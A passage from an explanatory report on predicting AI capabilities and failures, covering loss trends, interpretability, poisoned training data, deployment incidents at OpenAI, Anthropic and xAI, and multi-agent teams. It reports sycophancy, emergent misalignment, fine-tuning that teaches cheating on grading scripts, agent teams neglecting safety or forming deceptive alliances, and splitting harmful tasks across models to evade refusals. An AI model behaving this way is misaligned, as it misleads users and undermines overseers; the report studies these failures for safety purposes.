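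METR's estimates of the multiple range from four to ten, depending on how analysts fit the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The multiple is also inflated because the earlier slope is close to zero. If the earlier decline had been 0.044 a year, the same recent progress would be only a 3.5-fold acceleration.

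One explanation is that OpenAI caught up on work it had put off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the steep section will end once OpenAI clears the backlog, and extrapolating from it would give forecasts that are far too fast. gw presents this as the default explanation unless a better one is found, not as established fact.

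The measurement may account for part of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's held-out sample is small and that the company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. One of his concerns is that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that open models' losses on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated. That makes Ord's explanation about code less likely, though OpenAI's training data could differ from that of open models.

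For most of this period, loss and scores on the capabilities index have not moved together. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over the same period, the company's scores on Epoch's index rose from 126 to 153. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

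Loss then fell suddenly in 2026, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a matching break. As a possible explanation, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat, and slower progress could offset the gains from a falling loss.

Anthropic released its loss curve on December 4, 2026. Its loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. The companies used different text, so their loss levels are not directly comparable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects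 that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which greatly increased capabilities with almost no change in loss.

Forecasting a model's loss accurately is not enough to predict which abilities it will have. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level on OpenAI's graph.

### The record of human forecasters

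People can consider things that a fitted line leaves out, such as a company's plans or a new training method, but their record is also mixed. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and AI experts whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

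The institute later reviewed that question together with three about AI benchmarks. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. However, one mistaken belief about the general pace of AI would produce all four errors, so they are not independent evidence of poor judgement.

Some forecasters overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August, scored 74.5%.

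Results from early 2026 allow a rough check of METR's trend. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. A seven-month doubling time implied about 7.5 hours by April 2026, and the faster trend implied about 12. Globaia gives the figure as roughly 17 hours. Both projections were too low, but METR had revised its test in the meantime and considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

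### Planning for a failed forecast

Companies can prepare for surprises by testing often and leaving a margin for error. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for new tests of dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were additional computing power. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised their rules.

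Anthropic's policy also aimed for a sixfold safety margin in effective compute. The warning tests were meant to be sensitive enough that any model passing them would remain below the danger threshold even if its effective compute then grew sixfold. Because testing was due after each fourfold increase, a model that had just passed should not have been able to reach the threshold before its next test.

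A margin in effective compute works only if ability grows gradually with that compute. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition came with a thirteenfold increase in size, and a sixfold margin would have covered only about two thirds of that increase on a logarithmic scale. Companies also need to count every source of progress. A trigger tied to pretraining alone would have registered little difference between GPT-4o and o3. A calendar deadline is a useful second trigger because companies may miss some of that progress.

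Threshold tests may therefore fail to give advance warning of a step change. A model that solves no tasks in a dangerous category could be one release or many years away from solving most of them. Results from an earlier checkpoint can also mislead. An earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview seemed no better than a competitor's model. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, which would make a suitable margin harder to set. Tests of a finished model can still detect a jump before release, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview.

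Restricting access was a way to make up for the missing warning. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that could use it to repair their software before attackers had anything similar. How much time they have depends on how soon another company releases an equally capable model. Restricting access also does not reduce risks inside Anthropic or its partners, which have the model from the start.

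Limits based on loss would apply earlier, before a company knows what a new model can do, and would not require anyone to predict which dangerous ability comes next. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as a series of "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

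Such a limit would leave other routes to progress open. Lorica reports that Anthropic is concerned companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which poses its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to develop better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit was lifted.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on loss, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its loss before post-training and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. Progress would have continued at 52% of the normal pace, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that this estimate applies directly to the leading companies. If a cap led them to move money and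 researchers into post-training, progress at a fixed loss could be faster than it was without one.

A company could also game the measurement. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be as capable as any other model, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

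## Whether understanding a network's parts predicts its behaviour

Forecasts based on scores and loss leave out how a model works internally. But its developer can inspect every weight and every number the model computes, so researchers have also tried to predict a model's behaviour from how its parts work. Anthropic (2023) described the aim of this field, mechanistic interpretability, as understanding each component of a network and how the components interact, in order to reason about the behaviour of the whole. A developer with that understanding might find a rare failure by recognising the mechanism behind it, even if no test query had ever triggered it.

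### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which adds its results to a running total for every token. Attention layers contain heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers between the attention layers contain neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the running total. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the total. After the last layer, the network converts the total into scores for the possible next tokens.

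A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as a city or a piece of French text. A circuit is a group of parts that carry out a task together. Researchers almost completely understand the circuit of the clock-arithmetic network described earlier, but that network has only one layer.

Early evidence suggested that some neurons respond to several unrelated features, which makes a large network harder to read. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons spreads each feature over several neurons, so each neuron takes part in several unrelated features. To separate the features, researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum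 of a few features from a large dictionary.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether features learned by autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' messages. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations fitted to labelled examples, did better than detectors built from the autoencoders' features, especially on kinds of message missing from the training examples. The team then gave work on autoencoders a lower priority. Probes don't help much with unknown failures, though, because fitting one requires examples of what it should detect.

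### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether locating a piece of information in a network shows researchers which part to change. The test used 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact by causal tracing. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% as the city of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the numbers that represented "The Space Needle" cut this to 0.1%. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the probability returned. If the probability rose to 46%, the restored layers would have a tracing effect of about 0.5.

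Next, they changed the weights of a single layer to make the model give a false answer, and repeated this at different layers. At layer 6, which the editing method usually targets, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

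Edits worked almost perfectly at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation in success for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing also explained little when they used other editing methods, or tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. It never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. One possible reason is that all the layers add to the same running total, so a change at one layer can outweigh information from several others. Tracing shows where the unedited network carries a fact, which need not be the best place to change it.

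### When other parts compensate

Researchers can also test how important a part is by removing it, which usually means replacing its output with the output it gives on unrelated text. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. After they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

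The effect is surprising because nothing in the model's training had directly prepared it for missing layers. Its developers had not used dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after removing single attention heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 directly to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. The compensation varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

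Part of this repair comes from rescaling. Before computing the final scores, the network divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the total, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. For example, if the correct token's score was 15 and the head supplied 0.5 of it, the remaining 14.5 might grow by 2% to 14.79. Removing the head would then lower the score by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of the repair.

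Because of self-repair, researchers can't predict the effect of removing several parts by adding up the effects of removing each one. Removing either of two attention heads might leave the model's refusals intact, while removing both might stop them. Testing every pair among 1,000 heads would take 499,500 experiments, and testing every group of three would take about 166 million. Removing a single part still provides some information, because other parts usually compensate only partly for its loss. But averaging the effect over many prompts can hide the few prompts where that part matters most.

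### Proofs from circuits

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied a stricter test to explanations of a network, asking whether they can support a mathematical proof of how well it performs. They trained 151 one-layer networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

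The networks all use roughly the same method. Their single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest gets the most attention. The head then copies the number it attends to most. The table compares three ways of proving a lower bound on accuracy.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million possible inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
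| Use part of the explanation to check far fewer cases | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The first proof needs no understanding of the network, but it is infeasible for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs to check. The shorter proofs replace most of the checking with statements about how the network works. For instance, the order of the four numbers hardly matters, so the second proof checks only simplified sequences with at most three different numbers and assumes the least favourable order.

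The bound loosens because the explanation is incomplete, and a proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation omits. Suppose the right answer leads by 30 points and 100 unexplained parts can each move that lead by 1 point in either direction. If the parts act independently and at random, they will overturn the answer about once in 1,000 inputs. But they could also all reduce the lead at once, by 100 points in total, so a proof that includes no information about how they combine can't guarantee the right answer on any input.

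Gross and colleagues saw this gap in their own networks. When they deleted one of the parts that handle the order of the numbers, average accuracy changed by no more than 0.01 percentage points. The leftover parts looked like harmless noise in experiments, but the researchers could not assume this in their proofs. When they bounded those parts in a simpler way, one proof guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003% for the same networks.

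A better explanation leaves less to assume, so it allows a tighter bound for the same amount of calculation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a test of explanations found by other methods. Passing this test would be strong evidence that an explanation left out nothing important. However, Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of unexplained noise as a key obstacle to using the method on larger models.

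### Neurons that may be easier to read

Explanations would be easier to find if networks were less tangled than researchers had thought. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, including Cammarata, had misread its early evidence for superposition. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share.

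Cammarata also returned to the image model in which researchers had found that neuron. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. But 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret in a version that had the same size and training data but included architectural improvements that have since become common.

Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits described with neurons are about as sparse as those described with sparse autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and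 a Gospel writer, and added the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

*Media Monitor* also quotes sceptics, including Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Another, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's objection could hold even if any one neuron can be read, because researchers would still have to work out how billions of weights act together.

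### Average fit and rare failures

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how few neurons a model needs by keeping the most active neurons in each layer for each token and setting the rest to zero. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons (about 7.8%) raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

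That result is impressive for ordinary text, but we can learn almost nothing from it about rare failures. Suppose the model's loss is 2, so that a 2.9% rise is 0.058. Suppose also that one token in a million belongs to a harmful answer, and that the reduced model lacks the mechanism behind that answer, which raises its loss on those tokens by 20. The average loss then rises by only 0.00002, about 1/2,900 of the increase that Tigges and colleagues observed. An explanation based on the reduced model could therefore match the original closely on average and still omit the entire harmful mechanism.

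The same problem affects descriptions of single neurons. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, but these neurons can have other jobs too. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would be right nearly every time. Even the small networks that Gross and colleagues studied had an exception, which was that copying was unreliable for numbers below about 7. This mattered only when all four numbers were that small, which happened in about 0.01% of inputs. If real users sent mostly small numbers, it would matter far more often.

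Testing an explanation of a neuron on more text is unlikely to help, because the added text probably won't include the inputs that cause rare failures either. Researchers can instead search for inputs that activate the neuron in unusual ways, or examine its weights directly. Either approach would help only if they knew which of a model's many neurons to examine and could recognise a dangerous combination.

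The number of parts to examine also grows with model size. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) welcomes the work on neurons but compares it with the field's original ambitions, which included anticipating harmful behaviour before anyone encounters it. It also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on their unpublished architectures.

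### Internal measurements in audits

An incomplete explanation of a network can still help check for a particular concern. Anthropic already measures internal activity when it audits models, for example to score how aware Claude Mythos 5.2 was of being tested. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether individual neurons in open models could be used for such checks. Neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labels.

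Shone and Dunlap also changed how models behaved by using neurons, and this worked about as well as methods that require training. Changing a part and seeing the predicted change in behaviour is better evidence than a correlation, although the size of the change may vary by prompt because of self-repair. Comparing the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of the original helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had planted.

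In another experiment, Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods, which developers sometimes use to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Most of the methods in the experiment seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A test of the model's answers could miss this, and the model's low scores would then understate what somebody could recover from it. An internal measurement can therefore indicate an elicitation gap even when it can't predict how often a model will fail.

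### Estimating outputs from the weights

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), written for the Alignment Research Center, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues try to calculate how often a network gives an output without running it on any inputs or needing a person to understand each part. To do this, they calculate how the whole distribution of inputs changes as it passes through the network.

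For one neuron, the calculation is short. Suppose the neuron adds three times one input to four times another, and both inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The sum also follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of

√(3² + 4²) = 5.

If the neuron replaces negative sums with zero, its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. The sum exceeds 15, which is three standard deviations, about once in 740 inputs. Sampling would take thousands of inputs to measure that rate even roughly.

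In later layers, the sums no longer exactly follow a normal distribution. Wu and colleagues correct for this with cumulants, a series of numbers that begins with the averages and the correlations between neurons and continues with finer details of the distribution's shape. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but usually gives a better estimate.

They tested the method on networks with random weights and 256 neurons in each layer. With two hidden layers, its mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with the same computing power. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling, though the theory predicts that it would outperform sampling again in wider networks.

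The advantage was especially large for rare events. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much compute as running 5,695 inputs. Sampling that many inputs would almost always have given an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu's splitting method, by contrast, still needs sampled inputs to start from.

Wu and colleagues' method succeeds where the proofs struggled because it doesn't assume the worst case. In a wide random network, the details it leaves out are small and mostly cancel, so it still gives a good estimate, though not a bound. There is no such assurance after training, which could make 100 small effects push in the same direction on a particular kind of input, as an attacker who planted a backdoor would intend. The estimate for that input could then be far too low.

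Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover only untrained networks. They suggest separating a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, and expect that finding the structure would require a record of how training changed the weights. They conjecture that with such a record, calculation could match any method based on sampling. They call this a bold claim, since it would mean one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for the questions people will ask a chatbot.

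### Training data whose effects do not add up

The same question applies to training data, because developers often check a dataset piece by piece before using it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The same code did not have this effect when the requests in the training data explained that it was for a class. Checking the code alone would not have shown how the dataset would affect the model.

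In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding harmless examples to a dataset can make it more harmful. They fine-tuned a small model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. When given that instruction after training, the model produced misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before training. They then mixed the cheating examples with clean ones that had an ordinary instruction, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned. The rate rose to 16%, and the misbehaviour was more severe.

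Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the programming task and the unusual instruction, so either could account for the bad behaviour. Suppose training attributes 90% of the behaviour to the task and 10% to the instruction. Questions about other subjects will then produce little of the behaviour, even with the instruction. The clean examples contain the task without the bad behaviour, which rules out the task as the cause. Training that includes them therefore attributes the behaviour to the instruction, which can then produce it on other questions.

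The rate of misaligned answers did not change with an ordinary instruction, so a test that used only ordinary instructions would not have found the problem. The researchers saw similar effects in other small models, including an image classifier trained on mislabelled digits. They constructed all the datasets themselves, so it is unclear how often such combinations arise by accident in a large model's data.

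Stress tests have also shown that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Checking every combination of datasets directly is impractical, because even 20 datasets can be combined in more than a million ways. Fine-tuning a small model on the final mixture and testing that model would take less compute, but a larger model might learn something different from the same data.

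## How a tested model fails as part of a larger system

A model can pass every test when tested alone and still fail in a product, because some failures occur only when the model interacts with its serving software, standing instructions, tools or other models. Three companies have explained how this happened to them in 2025.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

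The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering answer a 0.8-point advantage. The honest answer leads by 1.2 points with any one change and by 0.4 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.4, and training pushes the model towards it.

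OpenAI also tested the combined model. Its scores on standard tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

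The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy. It measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and training had just rewarded the model for earning them, so flattery could improve results in both training and the trial. A larger trial would have had the same weakness. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

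### Three faults in Claude's serving software

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. The cause was the software that ran the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes three overlapping faults:

- From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the system shared out its load made the error more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests.
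- From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. An English answer might suddenly contain Thai or Chinese characters.
- Also in late August, new code for choosing the next token exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip. The system sometimes failed to consider the most probable token.

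The compiler fault had been there for months, hidden by a workaround. Anthropic added the workaround in December 2024, after noticing that the most probable token sometimes disappeared. In August 2025, its engineers fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler fault. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour could change when engineers switched on debugging tools.

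Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, checked some answers by hand and released changes to small groups first. Anthropic says these checks missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and because the company relied too heavily on noisy tests. Suppose a model normally scores 80% on a 500-question test, and misrouting lowers its accuracy by 20 points on the requests affected. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 points, far less than the test's standard error of 1.8 points. Even if 16% are misrouted, it falls by only 3.2 points.

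Some users fared much worse than the average suggests, because once the system sent a request to the wrong server, it tended to send follow-ups there too. Engineers also had limited access to users' conversations for privacy reasons, and the symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

Anthropic decided to run quality tests continuously on the servers that its customers use. A test on separate, correctly configured servers would miss a routing error, no matter how many questions the test contained. OpenAI had a similar problem when it replayed conversations, and differences in software caused most of the largest forecasting errors, including the one for calculator hacking.

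### Old instructions in Grok

On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted praise of Adolf Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update the night before had added outdated instructions to the bot's instructions, and the update stayed live for 16 hours.

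xAI experimented with the instructions and blamed three of them. They told Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, reflecting the tone meant producing more of it. The failure therefore depended on the model, the instructions and the posts together, and a test that used only friendly posts could easily have missed it.

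xAI says that it normally tests a new model by itself and again after connecting it to the bot. In a letter to lawmakers obtained by Jewish Insider, its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, wrote that the company had not changed the model's parameters or training, and that the fault was confined to the software linking the bot to X. Lim also wrote that the bug departed sharply from the company's usual processes, which suggests that the update did not go through all the usual tests.

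Members of Congress had asked why people shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected Grok's training. Training and instructions could both have contributed, since instructions can only bring out text that a model is able to produce, and another model might have refused to follow them. xAI was also changing other instructions at the time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that Grok's system prompt now included an instruction to assume that media viewpoints were biased.

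After an earlier incident in May 2025, xAI promised to prevent anyone from modifying Grok's prompts without review. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked what checks the company had since introduced. Reviewing edits to the current prompt might not catch a code change that reactivates an old prompt.

### Accidents without a broken part

Safety researchers studied such interactions long before language models existed. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts interact in ways operators can't foresee, and tight coupling means that trouble spreads faster than people can respond. Adding a safety device can make matters worse because it adds another part that can interact with the rest. Anthropic's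 workaround, which fixed one fault and hid another, is a small example.

Critics object that complexity and tight coupling are hard to measure, so people can easily attribute them to a system after an accident. Researchers at Berkeley pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have both properties but few serious accidents. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that many disasters are better explained by poor management, including ignored warnings. The GPT-4o case partly supports Hopkins, because testers gave a warning, though a vague one.

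Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 versions of one program, treats safety as a problem of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that an accident can happen even when every part meets its specification, if nothing keeps their combined behaviour within safe limits. In her method, analysts list the circumstances in which each control action would be dangerous, then look for missing controls. For Grok, they might ask which software can add instructions and how anyone would notice an unwanted one. Critics say the method takes a lot of expert work, its results depend on the analysts, and it gives no probability of an accident. It can help a developer decide what to test, but it can't predict how often the product will fail.

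### Teams of agents

Developers increasingly have several agents share a task, often copies of the same model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. Each task set a business goal against an ethical one, such as a bank's profits against fair lending. The teams did better on the business goals but worse on the ethical ones.

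With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than the team, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, while in teams the willing members stopped emailing those that refused and finished without them. But when Shen and colleagues excluded all refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also found a gap.

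A developer can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from a model's own score. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would therefore cost at least

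(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

No program could meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one the agents would sacrifice. A team of one manager and eight programmers caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than a single agent did, by about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But on another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested.

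Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one piece, and agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe. Those that noticed a problem often ignored it or treated it as someone else's job. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable fix was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and have the manager write a safety specification.

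Several researchers worked on both studies. They chose tasks in which safety and profit conflict, so the results don't show how often ordinary teams cause harm. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also notes that such studies don't establish that the single agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so a team may sometimes expose a weakness its members already had. However, *MAEBE* (2025) found that a model's answers to moral dilemmas did not generally predict a group's answers, partly because the agents pushed one another towards more extreme positions.

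The abilities of a team of agents are also hard to predict. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with matched computing budgets. The largest improvement over a single agent was 80.8%, in financial analysis, where agents can research different questions separately. The largest decline was 70.0%, in a planning task set in Minecraft, where each step depends on the previous ones.

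Kim and colleagues then tried to predict scores for combinations they had held out. A formula based on the model's general ability, the numbers of tools and agents, and measures of coordination explained 36.3% of the variation. Adding the single agent's score on the same task did not help (35.8%). The full formula explained only 37.3%, but it identified the best structure for 87% of held-out combinations. It is therefore more useful for choosing a team structure than for predicting the team's score.

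Coordination can be harder still when each agent serves a different user. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), agents ran jobs for researchers who shared a limited computing budget. With Claude Opus 5, one agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they could not. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen, so a trial with four agents could be a poor guide to a deployment with sixteen.

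Direct messages between agents did not always help. Teams of Opus 5 agents scheduling urgent clinic appointments succeeded in 81.0% of cases without them and 69.5% with them. But three explicit instructions, including one to finish a booking before ending the call, raised the messaging team's success rate to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Paliskara and colleagues found that different remedies worked in different environments.

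### How errors spread

The chance of an error grows with the number of agents, as it does with the number of steps in a long task. If ten agents each make an error 2% of the time, independently of one another, at least one error will occur in 18% of tasks. If a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, at least one gets through in about 4% of tasks. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) similarly derives that the opportunities for failure grow roughly in proportion to the number of agents without an effective review step. But a reviewer who checks each piece of work separately may miss a problem in how the pieces fit together.

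In practice, tasks often fail for other reasons, and some errors do no damage. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members could not communicate, and 4.4-fold in teams with a central coordinator. These figures, drawn from records of the agents' work, measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of failed tasks. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. A developer who multiplied a single agent's failure rate by 17 would greatly overestimate the team's failure rate.

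Errors can also spread through files and accounts that outlast a single run, as they did in AISI's July 2026 incident. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the assembled system over many rounds, because such failures take time to develop. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) warns that agents that avoid deceptive alliances when tested alone may form them when connected in certain communication networks.

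### Safe models that enable harm together

A developer can assemble its own team of agents for a test, but it has much less control over which other models its users have. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies harmful tasks that a person can split into a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful one. A strong model with good safety training refuses the whole task, and a weak model with little of that training isn't capable of it. An attacker can give the harmless part to the strong model and the rest to the weak one.

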